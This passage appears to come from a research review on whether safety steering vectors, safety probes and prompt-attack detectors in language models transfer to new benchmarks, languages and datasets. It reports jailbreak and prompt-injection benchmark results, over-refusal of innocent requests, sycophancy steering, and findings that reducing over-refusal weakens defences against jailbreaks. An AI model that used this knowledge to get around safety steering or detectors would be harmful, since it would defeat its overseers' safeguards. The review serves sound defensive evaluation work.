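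The evidence on harmless requests is narrower. The edit doubled refusals of harmless instructions without the gate but left them near their original level with it. However, the harmless test prompts come from the same CAST release as the calibration requests, and they are short and plain, with a median length of nine words. Zhang and colleagues did not test innocent requests that sound alarming, which are the most likely to trigger a gate by mistake.

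### Why the independent set showed the larger gain

One would expect a vector to do best close to home, but REACT gained 52.99 points on StrongREJECT and only 27.48 on the related pool. Part of the reason is the starting point. Without any intervention, 71% of outputs on StrongREJECT were unsafe or malformed, against 53% on the related pool, so there was more to repair. A fairer comparison divides each gain by the largest gain possible:

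share of headroom = (after − before) / (100 − before)

Zhang and colleagues use this ratio in another experiment. Applied to their main results, and to their tests of the ungated edit on two smaller models, it gives:

| Model | Gain, StrongREJECT | Gain, related pool | Share of headroom, StrongREJECT | Share of headroom, related pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 17.8 points | 12.6 points | 20% | 17% |
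| Qwen, 7 billion | 38.7 points | 27.9 points | 48% | 46% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 53.0 points | 27.5 points | 75% | 52% |

StrongREJECT's starting point left more room for a gain, so it would have shown the larger gain even if the vector had achieved the same share of the possible gain on both sets. The difference in starting points accounts for about half of the difference between the two gains on the smallest model and about four-fifths on the 7-billion-parameter model. On the 8-billion-parameter model it accounts for less than two-fifths, so most of the difference must come from something else.

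The requests themselves probably help explain why REACT's vector did better on StrongREJECT, the independent set, than on the related pool. On the same model, the adapted version of CAST used 51% of the headroom on StrongREJECT and 43% on the related pool, and the edit at the end of the prompt used 60% and 43%. The three methods intervene in different ways, so a quirk of REACT's vector would not explain why they all did better on StrongREJECT. Llama Guard does not seem to be responsible either, because the gap is wider with other judges. A human annotator read 100 pairs of outputs from each set and found that the safe share rose from 33% to 87% on StrongREJECT but only from 41% to 63% on the related pool. The related pool represents its 45 topics equally, including milder ones such as copyright. The model may be less inclined to refuse requests on those milder topics, which would give a vector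 less to strengthen, but nobody has tested this explanation.

The comparison therefore cannot reveal how much the vector lost by leaving its home collection, since the two sets differ in difficulty as well as in origin. To separate the two, a researcher could compute a second vector from StrongREJECT's own prompts, keep some of those prompts back, and try both vectors on them:

transfer loss on B = gain from a vector calibrated on B − gain from a vector calibrated on A

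The frozen and recalibrated vectors are tested on the same prompts, so comparing their gains cancels out prompt difficulty and measures the loss from transfer. For REACT's vector, that loss might be large or close to zero, and a gain of 53 points is compatible with either.

Measured gains are small when the unmodified model is already fairly safe. Zhang and colleagues ran a single trial on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model not trained on R1's outputs. Without any edit, 77% to 82% of its outputs on StrongREJECT were safe. New vectors for the first four token positions raised that share by two to six points, and one for the fifth lowered it by about five.

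### What the transferred vector changes

The vector acts at a familiar point in the response, even if the test prompts were unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues examined 819 unedited responses to StrongREJECT requests and found that the model nearly always opens its reasoning the same way. The first token was "Okay" in 85% of the responses, the second was a comma in all of them, the third was "so" in 99.8% and the fourth was "I" in 95%. The edit falls on "so". In one run, it changed the next word in 94% of the pairs they could compare, always from "I" to "the".

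They then separated the effect of that one word from the effect of the altered activation. Changing only the next word raised the share of safe outputs on StrongREJECT by 49.57 points, compared with 50.67 for the full edit. Editing the activation but forcing the original next word lowered the share by 0.24 points. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from changing that one word, after which the model usually refuses.

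This may be why the vector transfers so well between benchmarks. If the model starts its reasoning with the same few words whatever the request, the edit is applied in nearly the same context on every benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues made the model begin with neutral phrases such as "First," and searched again for the best place to apply the vector, its best gain fell from 55 points to between 8 and 15. The new openings themselves made the model safer, which left less room for improvement, but the gain also fell as a share of that room, from 77% to between 34% and 43%. They conclude that the vector transfers onto the model's own way of refusing and does not capture a general, style-independent sense of safety. Consistent with this, in 77% of the StrongREJECT cases where the edit turned an unsafe answer into a safe one, the opening words resembled the model's usual refusals more than the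 calibration answers.

Their experiments with token positions also show how recalibration can mislead. A vector trained for the fourth token lowered the share of safe outputs by 2.32 points, but the vector from the third token, applied unchanged at the fourth, raised it by 45.42 points. The bad result therefore came from the new vector rather than the position. Zhang and colleagues repeated the training three times at each position, holding the strength constant. The three vectors for the third token raised the share by 49.57, 48.72 and 49.21 points, while those for the fourth changed it by 28.57, −0.49 and 6.35. A researcher who gets a bad score after recalibrating on a new benchmark may likewise have trained a poor vector by chance, and can check by training several.

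### Probes tested on unseen sources

Zhang and colleagues also trained probes to tell from the activations whether a response was safe or unsafe. These probes play no part in the intervention. The examples came from nine sources, none of which supplied any of the test benchmarks. In one test, the researchers grouped the sources into six families, trained on five and tested on the sixth, repeating this for each family. Some sources contained only safe responses, so they paired each of those with unsafe responses from a collection called HarmThoughts. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the best probe for each family scored as follows:

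| Family left out | AUC | Improvement over the prompt alone |
|---|---|---|
| ReasoningShield, first training part | 0.909 | 0.001 |
| ReasoningShield, second training part | 0.807 | 0.013 |
| ReasoningShield, test part | 0.920 | 0.066 |
| STAR (safe) and HarmThoughts (unsafe) | 0.929 | 0.012 |
| AIDSAFE (safe) and HarmThoughts (unsafe) | 1.000 | 0.118 |
| UnsafeChain (safe) and HarmThoughts (unsafe) | 0.995 | 0.086 |

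The last two scores are suspiciously high, because the probes reached them at the first token of the reasoning, when the model has hardly begun to consider the request. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to differences in source or format. Every safe example in those two families comes from one source and every unsafe example from another, so a probe can succeed with a dataset shortcut, a feature that predicts the label only because it reveals the source. The researchers warn against citing the six-family average of 0.927 as evidence of transfer. Without these two families, the average is 0.891.

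The STAR family is constructed the same way, so its results are somewhat suspect too. All three mixed families also draw their unsafe half from HarmThoughts, so leaving one out may still have left HarmThoughts responses in the training data. The ReasoningShield families avoid this problem because each contains both safe and unsafe responses. On those families, reading the model's reasoning was hardly better than reading the prompt.

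A stricter check used safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts, so the prompt could not reveal the label. A classifier that saw only the prompt scored an AUC of 0.500, as expected. A probe on activations from the early reasoning scored 0.698, but text length alone scored 0.826 and word counts scored 0.966. The activations contain some information about safety, but on this evidence crude features of the text predict it better. Leaving out a source is therefore not enough when the safe and unsafe examples differ in ways unrelated to safety.

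### AlphaSteer in two experiments

AlphaSteer did very well in the hands of its inventors and almost nothing in the REACT comparison. The method tries to avoid a familiar defect of fixed vectors. When Sheng and colleagues added a fixed refusal vector to every activation of Llama 3.1 8B, the model rejected every attack in their tests, but it also stopped answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. Its compliance on those fell from 92.4% to 4.0%. AlphaSteer instead calculates a separate vector for each prompt:

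h′ = h + λΔh

Here h is the original activation, h′ is the steered one, λ is the strength, and Δ is a matrix that turns an activation into a steering vector. Sheng and colleagues want Δh to be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector for harmful ones. To keep Δh small for harmless prompts, they make the matrix respond only to the directions in which the activations of about 14,000 harmless prompts are weakest. To bring Δh close to the refusal vector for harmful prompts, they fit the matrix by least squares to 2,000 of them.

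Steering was tested on 100 AdvBench questions, each disguised by seven kinds of jailbreak. It raised the average share of attacks rejected from 48% to 92% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 21% to 97% for Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 25% to 98% for Gemma 2 9B. Llama's compliance with harmless questions that sound alarming fell only slightly, from 92.4% to 91.2%.

Sheng and colleagues report that, to limit leakage, they removed calibration prompts identical or similar in meaning to the test questions. They also report that none of the seven attacks occurred in the calibration data. They measured textual overlap with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short runs of words two texts share. The average score between calibration and test prompts was 0.050, and 98% of the test prompts scored below 0.3.

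These checks support the claim that the method works on unfamiliar attacks, but they are less convincing about unfamiliar requests. If a jailbreak wraps a question in a long story or writes it in code, the whole prompt may share few words with any calibration prompt even when the question closely paraphrases one. The 420 calibration prompts and 100 test prompts also add up to all 520 prompts in AdvBench, which suggests that the search for similar prompts removed none. Yet Souly and colleagues counted 24 AdvBench prompts that ask for bomb-making instructions. If the 100 test questions were a random sample, the chance that all 24 fell on the same side of the split is below 1%.

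A later test on two smaller Llama models used WildGuardTest, whose parent collection, WildGuardMix, had supplied 280 of the calibration prompts. All the harmful requests in these tests therefore came from collections that also supplied calibration prompts. The evidence that AlphaSteer spares harmless requests depends less on shared collections. For example, GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, was not a listed calibration source, and Llama solved 84% of its problems with steering and 81% without.

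In the REACT comparison, AlphaSteer raised the share of safe outputs on StrongREJECT from 29.06% to 31.87%. Zhang and colleagues fitted a new matrix for a different model, using their 170 pairs and 720 further requests, instead of testing the original matrix. They describe the result as a controlled adaptation and not a reproduction. The small gain is therefore not evidence that the original matrix fails to transfer. It also doesn't show a failure to transfer for the new matrix, which had almost no effect even on the pool related to its calibration data, where the share of safe outputs rose by only 0.15 points.

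Several differences could account for the failure. For a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, the matrix has nearly 17 million entries, and a few hundred harmful prompts may be too few to fit it. Zhang and colleagues chose a strength of 0.2 on their development prompts, while Sheng and colleagues had used 0.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. The original tests used disguised requests on ordinary chat models, while the adaptation was tested with plain requests on a reasoning model, a type Sheng and colleagues said they had not tried. The comparison shows that AlphaSteer's recipe needs more than a small calibration set and its standard settings to work on a new model. Whether the original matrices would protect their own models on StrongREJECT is still unknown.

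### A split by behaviour inside HarmBench

Tran and colleagues split HarmBench by behaviour, so no harmful behaviour in the test set had appeared in training. Their method, BarrierSteer, trains small neural networks to recognise activations from unsafe answers. As the model generates text, BarrierSteer checks each new activation and, if the networks classify it as unsafe, calculates the smallest change that moves it towards the safe region.

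They disguised the requests with nine kinds of attack and averaged the attack success rate over all nine. The average fell from 51.2% to 0.8% on Ministral 8B, from 23.9% to 0.7% on Qwen2 1.5B, from 6.1% to 1.3% on Llama 2 7B, and from 19.5% to zero on Gemma 2 9B. The zero calls for some caution because the test has only 80 behaviours. If each behaviour is an independent trial, no successes in 80 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7% at the 95% confidence level.

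The test used new behaviours but the same nine attacks that had produced the training prompts, and the HarmBench classifier that had labelled the training answers also scored the test. If that classifier misses some kind of harmful answer, the networks will learn to miss it too, and the test will not reveal the mistake. Tran and colleagues used a tenth attack, which adapts to the defended model, only for testing. Its success rate fell from 74% to 19.6% on Ministral and from 72% to 1.6% on Llama 2. On Gemma it fell only from 70% to 53%, with a standard deviation of 23 points across training runs.

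A further experiment on WildGuardMix used 14 networks, each trained on one topic and tested on unseen prompts from all 14 topics. Without steering, Qwen2 gave harmful answers to 22.8% of the test prompts. Steering with one network reduced this to 4.7% on average, and steering with all 14 together reduced it to 0.9%. Training on one topic evidently helped with others, but every prompt came from the same collection.

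Fixed vectors did poorly on the HarmBench split. Tran and colleagues computed a difference in means from the same training answers and added it to the activations at one layer, but the attack success rate on Ministral only went from 51.2% to 51.3%. Sheng and colleagues' fixed vector, by contrast, had made models refuse nearly everything. It was also a difference in means, but it contrasted prompts that the model refused with prompts that it answered, using activations from the end of the prompt. Tran and colleagues contrasted safe with unsafe answers and averaged the activations over the answer's tokens. The models and steering strengths also differed. Whatever its cause, the weak result on Ministral came from testing the vector on the collection it was computed from, so it is not evidence about transfer.

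SaP, the closest alternative to BarrierSteer, also learns a safe region but gives it flat boundaries. On the 80 unseen behaviours, SaP reduced the attack success rate on Ministral from 51.2% with no defence to 23.9%, but raised it slightly on Llama 2, from 6.1% to 6.9%. Tran and colleagues say these figures may differ from published ones because some earlier evaluations included behaviours from the training set. SaP's scores from those evaluations are not directly comparable with BarrierSteer's, which were measured on unseen behaviours.

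## Steering vectors under changed languages, topics and rules

When researchers swap one benchmark for another, as in the REACT and refusal-direction experiments, the new prompts differ in topic, wording and difficulty at once. Some studies instead deliberately change one property, so there are fewer possible explanations for a drop in the score. Most of these studies steer behaviours other than refusal.

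### Added instructions

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a single trait, such as a preference for immediate rewards. To get a vector for each dataset, they subtracted the mean activation for answers that don't show the trait from the mean activation for answers that do. They added the vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and recorded how strongly the model preferred the trait's answer. Their measure, steerability, is the slope of the best-fit line through those seven results.

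Steering was unreliable even before Tan and colleagues changed the prompts. In several datasets, it pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions, which an average over the dataset conceals. The position of the answer was partly responsible. In the calibration data, the answer showing the trait was (A) as often as (B), yet some vectors still worked better when that answer was (A) and others when it was (B).

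To test transfer, Tan and colleagues added an instruction to show or suppress the trait, either in the system prompt or before the user's question. They did not paraphrase the questions. Steering mostly worked well on the same datasets with and without the added text, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama 2 7B and 0.694 for Qwen 1.5 14B. A rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets, so it would still be 1 if every vector lost half its effect. On average the vectors lost some effect, especially on Qwen. Tan and colleagues conclude that vectors transfer reasonably well overall but are brittle for several traits.

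They also compared frozen and recalibrated vectors on the same prompts, which the REACT experiments did not do:

relative steerability = steerability with the frozen vector / steerability with a recalibrated vector

The ratio tended to be higher when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the added text, although the correlation was weak (absolute value 0.26 for Llama and 0.46 for Qwen). Tan and colleagues consider this a problem because people usually want to steer a model towards something it does not already do.

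### Predictors of unreliable steering

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* re-examined 36 of these datasets with Llama 2 7B. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Separation between the two classes predicted which datasets would steer well, and so did directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair's activation difference and the final vector. If the differences point in many directions, their average represents few of them. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also finds that simple measures of separation correlate with steerability across model families, after controlling for major confounders.

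*Understanding Unreliability* compared seven formats for the calibration prompts, some with an added instruction or worked examples, and none clearly outperformed the others. Vectors for the same trait from different formats had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but their success was usually correlated across datasets. A low cosine similarity between a frozen vector and a recalibrated one is therefore weak evidence that the frozen vector transfers poorly, since two very different vectors can work about equally well.

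Separation and directional agreement would both increase if the two classes in the calibration data differed in some incidental way, such as grammar. Researchers can use these measures to discard unpromising vectors early, but they still need to test the remaining ones on data from another source.

### From English to four other languages

In October 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues introduced SteerScope in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. The suite compares 23 steering methods and baselines on two Gemma 2 models. The task is to make a model include a given concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. Yang and colleagues treat English as the home setting and test the same interventions on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

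GPT-4o-mini rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the concept (C), addresses the instruction (I) and reads fluently (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a model gets no credit for mentioning the concept while ignoring the question. The gain is the steered model's average score minus the unsteered model's in the same language, and retention compares gains:

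retention = average gain in the four other languages / gain in English

Suppose a steering vector produces a gain of 0.40 in English, 0.26 in Spanish, 0.22 in Italian, 0.14 in Chinese and 0.10 in Korean (invented figures). The average gain outside English is 0.18, so retention is 0.18/0.40 = 45%. Retention in individual languages ranges from 65% in Spanish to 25% in Korean, which the average doesn't show.

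The table shows four of the methods on the smaller Gemma model, with the English figure before each slash and the average for the other languages after it. Prompt Steering puts a short text about the concept before the instruction. DiffMean is the plain difference in means, A-PSR learns a vector and a gate that varies its strength, and FLAS trains a network to transform the activations.

| Method | Gain in concept rating | Loss in relevance | Loss in fluency | Retention |
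|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Steering | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 1.00 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.92 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 | 0.46 |
| FLAS | 1.06 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.15 / 0.28 | 0.43 |

DiffMean and FLAS have almost the same retention for different reasons. DiffMean's vector expressed the concept just as well in the other languages as in English, but it damaged the rest of the answer more than twice as much. FLAS lost over half of its effect on the concept. DiffMean's pattern was more common. Of the 13 methods in the full table, 11 reduced relevance more in other languages than in English, and 9 reduced fluency more.

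Retention compares one vector's effects on different prompts, whereas Tan and colleagues' ratio compares different vectors' effects on the same prompts. Without recalibrated vectors, low retention could mean that a vector is tied to English, or that the model is easier to derail in Korean whatever vector one adds. Retention is also biased against adjustable methods, because Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on the English test prompts, which inflates the English gain and so lowers retention. The bias is probably small, since they chose only one strength per method across all the concepts.

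### From one kind of harm to another

Harmful requests differ in topic as well as language, and a vector calibrated mostly on one topic might fail on others. Tran and colleagues found that training on one topic helped with the rest, but all their prompts came from one collection. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed both topic and collection, building each intervention from AdvBench requests in one category of harm and testing it on a different category in another collection, HEx-PHI. The five test categories were adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation.

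They excluded calibration requests that belonged to both categories. When they tested transfer from malware to privacy, for example, they left out requests for malware that steals personal data. Otherwise, an apparent transfer between topics might only reflect requests that the two topics share.

For almost every pair of categories, an intervention built from one substantially reduced harmful answers in the other. General caution is unlikely to explain the result, because Orgad and colleagues measured it with the models' ability to refuse disabled. The source changed along with the topic, which would have made a failure hard to interpret, but success under both changes is stronger evidence than success under only one. The result is only indirect evidence about steering, because the interventions alter the model's weights rather than adding a vector to its activations.

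### Vectors that encode an answer label

A vector can also raise a score by favouring one answer regardless of the question. For example, in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked models whether one statement entails or contradicts another. "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". A one-billion-parameter Llama model answered "entailment" almost every time, so it got nearly all the entailments right and all the contradictions wrong.

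Yuan and Vlachos computed a vector from the difference between activations on successes and on failures. They wanted it to capture sound reasoning, but success and failure coincided almost perfectly with the two labels, so the vector also captured the difference between the labels. When they applied it only to contradictions, accuracy rose to 100%, which made it look as if the vector had repaired the model's reasoning.

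Cross-rule transfer tests that interpretation in three steps:

1. Find types of question that use the same answer labels and that the unsteered model already answers correctly at least 95% of the time.
2. Apply the vector to all of them.
3. Count the new errors and check which label they carry.

Accuracy on 500 entailment questions fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" 298 times. Better reasoning should not have changed correct answers. A standard check for side effects on trivia questions would have missed these errors, because "contradiction" is never the answer to one.

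Other results support the diagnosis. Adding a constant to the model's score for the favoured label gave the same accuracy as the vector on three further reasoning tests. The vector had no effect when applied only while the model wrote out its reasoning, and produced the full improvement when applied only at the final label.

The paper's evidence about steering strength is inconsistent, though. According to its text, no strength fixes the contradictions without ruining the entailments. Its table shows 100% accuracy on the original benchmark at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and accuracy falls to 68% only at 1.5, the strength used in the audit. If the table is right, a weaker vector might have passed, so the diagnosis is secure only for a strength of 1.5.

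The same mistake is easy to make with refusal, where testing on harmless requests serves the same purpose as the entailment questions. It shows whether a vector makes the model refuse everything.

### Random vectors as a comparison

Large changes to a model's activations can alter its answers even when the direction has nothing to do with the intended concept. Researchers therefore often compare their vector with random ones. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, examined how much such a comparison can establish. Their main vector was meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, that is, less inclined to agree with a user who is wrong. They compared it with 320 vectors of each of three types, and scaled every vector to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts by about the same amount:

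- Isotropic vectors point in random directions in the whole activation space.
- PCA-subspace vectors are random mixtures of the eight directions in which the activations vary most.
- Sign-randomised vectors use the original calibration pairs, but chance decides which member of each pair counts as the positive example.

The real vector's average effect on 128 test questions was 4.23 on the scale of the model's raw answer scores.

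| Comparison vectors | Effect at the 95th percentile | Vectors that beat the real one | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| PCA-subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

Four successes among 320 sign-randomised vectors give a p-value of (4 + 1)/(320 + 1) = 0.016, which misses the threshold of 0.01 that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. However, all four of those vectors had a cosine above 0.80 with the real one. Randomising the signs can preserve the direction. If every pair had exactly the same activation difference, the randomised sum would point along that difference or directly against it, unless it cancelled to zero, and adding more pairs would not change this. The comparison is therefore least able to distinguish the real vector from randomised ones when the pairs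 agree closely, which is also when steering tends to work best.

Isotropic vectors have the opposite weakness of being easy to beat, because in a space with thousands of dimensions they lie almost at right angles to the real vector. For one behaviour at one layer of one model, they still produced 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average, and vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real vector produced 73%. Beating isotropic vectors shows that direction matters, but many other directions might work nearly as well.

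Luo and colleagues also ran a transfer test that can distinguish truthfulness from a tendency to disagree with the user. They tested frozen vectors for Qwen and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 64 facts from OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Each fact appeared in two prompts, one where the user was wrong about it and one where the user was right. A vector that only makes the model disagree will improve its answers to the first prompt and worsen its answers to the second.

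They scored both models in two ways, by comparing complete answer choices and by comparing the likelihood of correct and incorrect continuations. All four scores rose when the user was wrong, but only Qwen's choice score also rose when the user was right, while the other three fell. DeepSeek's choice score, for example, rose by 0.31 for mistaken users and fell by 0.29 for correct ones.

Human ratings of freely written answers reversed this result. DeepSeek's vector raised the share of answers with the correct fact by 17 points when the user was wrong and did no harm when the user was right. Qwen's raised it by less than 2 points, indistinguishable from no effect. Neither result is definitive, because the test used only 64 facts and very short answers, but a researcher's choice of model would have depended on the scoring format.

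### Less over-refusal and more harmful compliance

Safety-trained models often refuse innocent requests that sound harmful, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. A vector that reduces this over-refusal is useful only if the model still refuses harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used 256 training examples from PHTest (innocent requests that sound harmful), JailbreakBench and Alpaca, and included refusing harmful requests in the behaviour to preserve.

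They then tested the vectors on further PHTest prompts, on the hard part of OR-Bench (another collection of innocent requests), and on harmful requests from JailbreakBench. In the last test they put 25 published jailbreak texts before 100 harmful requests, making 2,500 prompts. The table gives results for the difference in means, in per cent before and after steering:

| Model | Innocent requests answered, PHTest | Innocent requests answered, OR-Bench | Safe on harmful requests | Safe on harmful requests with a jailbreak |
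|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 84 → 92 | 43 → 58 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 84 → 94 | 52 → 86 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 68 → 100 | 64 → 95 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 63 → 81 | 35 → 54 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

The intended effect transferred to a new dataset on all four models. Safety on plain harmful requests changed little, apart from a drop of 8 points on the smaller Llama. With a jailbreak, safety fell by 15 to 28 points, and all five methods showed some decline on every model. A researcher who tested only OR-Bench and plain harmful requests would have missed most of the decline in safety.

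Goyal and Daumé's suggested explanation is that a jailbreak moves the activations of a harmful request towards the region where the model represents harmless ones, so a vector that increases compliance in that region also increases compliance with the disguised request. This is plausible but unproven, because their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of a much larger space.

JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful behaviours, so some requests may have been used for both calibration and testing. Any overlap is unlikely to explain the decline, because the calibration data paired harmful requests with refusals, which would probably have made the steered models look safer.

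### Calibration on very few examples

One of the five methods finds a vector by optimisation, adjusting it until the model becomes more likely to give the desired answers. On the larger Llama, this vector raised compliance with innocent requests by 4 points on PHTest, the collection it was fitted to, but lowered it by 21 points on OR-Bench. On Gemma, the method raised compliance on both collections, so optimised vectors do not always fail to transfer.

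A steering vector has thousands of adjustable numbers, so when it is optimised on a single example, many different vectors would produce the desired answer. Optimising on that example doesn't select for a vector that also works on other prompts. Success on the original prompt is therefore almost no evidence that the vector represents the intended concept, and the vector has to be tested on new prompts.

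A difference in means has less freedom, but with one example per class it can be extremely noisy. In the earlier worked example, reducing n from 128 to 1 would lower the cosine between the vector and the true difference from 0.71 to 0.09. The vector is much less noisy when the pairs are closely matched. *Understanding Unreliability* added instructions to show or avoid a trait and left out the answers. For most traits, the vector from ten such pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from 500. If the formula from the worked example holds here, a single pair would give about 0.7. Yang and colleagues found that DiffMean kept a relatively large share of its full effect with only a few examples, while A-PSR, FLAS and some other learned methods needed more.

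The added instructions made the vectors stable sooner but did not make them steer better. A vector built from such prompts may still be too narrow, because it may partly encode the model's response to the instruction. A test without any instruction, or with a differently worded one, would show how much of the effect depends on the original instruction.

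## Attack detectors scored with and without their own datasets

A steering vector changes a model's activations, while a detector only reads them. The simplest detector, a linear probe, multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the products and flags the prompt if the total is high enough:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Like a steering vector, w is a direction in activation space, and researchers fit both to contrasting sets of malicious and benign prompts. A probe can therefore pick up the same peculiarities of a dataset as a steering vector can.

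The effect of those peculiarities is much easier to measure for detectors than for steering vectors. To test a steering vector, researchers have to generate answers and judge them, and a low score may only mean that the new benchmark is harder. Detector prompts are already labeled, and refitting a probe on stored activations takes minutes. Researchers can therefore score the same prompts twice, first with a probe trained on other prompts from the same collection and then with one trained without that collection. The prompts are equally difficult both times, so the gap between the scores measures how much training on the same collection helps.

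### Two protocols on the same prompts

Fomin ran both protocols on the 18 datasets used for the source classifier, which contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email). For Llama 3.1 8B, Fomin recorded the final layer's activation at the end of each user message and trained a logistic regression, a linear probe that outputs a probability, on these activations.

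In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher shuffles all the prompts into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served as the test set. HarmBench contributes 400 prompts, so whenever about 80 of them are in the test part, the other 320 are in the training data. Leave-one-dataset-out keeps all 400 out of training:

scoreᵢ = Metric(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

Here Dᵢ is one dataset and f₋ᵢ is a probe trained on all the others. Fomin merged two password datasets that share a system prompt, which left 17 rounds.

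The AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out, which means a benign prompt outscored a malicious one in about 1 in 250 pairs and 1 in 11 pairs, respectively. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 points on Gemma 3 27B to 16.5 on the smallest Qwen model, although every cross-validated AUC exceeded 0.99. Fomin chose each model's layer by its leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, so the leave-one-dataset-out scores are, if anything, slightly too high.

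Part of the gap may come from how Fomin pooled the scores. The five cross-validation probes are nearly identical, but the 17 leave-one-out probes learn from different mixtures of datasets and may put their scores on different scales. That would lower a pooled AUC even if each probe ranked its own test prompts well. The best threshold did vary between datasets, from 0.01 to 0.73.

Measuring accuracy on each dataset separately avoids the pooling problem, but the result depends on a fixed threshold. For the six datasets with official test sets, the table compares accuracy on those sets with accuracy when the probe was not trained on the dataset. The two columns use different samples from each dataset.

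| Dataset | Malicious | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

AdvBench and HarmBench contain only malicious prompts, so neither has an AUC of its own. Fomin instead reports recall, the share of malicious prompts that the probe flags. When each dataset was left out of training, recall was 90.8% on AdvBench but only 42.8% on HarmBench. When the probe instead read the last template token before the answer, recall on HarmBench rose to 65.0%, but recall on LLMail, a set of email injections, fell from 71.4% to 29.1%.

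These two scores are also higher because a similar dataset remains in the training data. AdvBench stays in when HarmBench is left out, and vice versa. When Fomin left out both, combined recall on the two datasets fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Leaving out one dataset is therefore a weaker test when a similar one remains.

### How a dataset gives away its label

A probe can succeed on Mosscap without recognising attacks. Every prompt in the dataset is an attack, and every prompt follows the same system prompt, which tells the model to guard a password. A probe that flags the system prompt gets all of Mosscap right, but would presumably also flag a harmless question that followed it. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only one class, as Mosscap does, and a prompt's dataset is easy to identify from its activations. Fomin's dataset classifier was right for 96.6% of prompts, compared with 5.6% expected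 from guessing.

Single-class datasets explain only part of the drop. Accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points on the five datasets with a reasonable mixture of both classes when Fomin left them out. A mixed dataset can also contain shortcuts, for example if different writers produced its malicious and benign halves, as in the mixed families used to test REACT's probes.

To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features, each ideally standing for one concept. A probe trained on these features gives each one a weight. Coefficient retention measures how much of that weight survives when a dataset is missing from training:

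rⱼ = minimum over i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j with all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight without dataset i. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, 1.9 without Enron, 1.6 without AdvBench and 0.06 without jayavibhav. The ratios are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.03, so the feature's retention is 0.03. These weights are invented, but one real feature kept only 3% of its weight without jayavibhav. That feature was active much more often on malicious prompts than on benign prompts, so it would have looked like a reliable sign of an attack.

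Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama were shortcuts, as were 22 of 50 on Gemma. On Llama, the count would have been 7 at a cut-off of 0.3 and 28 at 0.7. Low retention can reflect either a quirk of one dataset or a real kind of attack that only one dataset contains. Six of the shortcuts traced back to Mosscap, and some of those may be genuine signs of password extraction.

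Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap. Fomin tried four ways of rebalancing the training data by dataset size, attack type or class, and none raised the leave-one-out score. Training the probe against an adversary that predicts the dataset added 0.4 points, but results for individual datasets were unstable. Zeroing the shortcut features on Gemma added 0.7 points.

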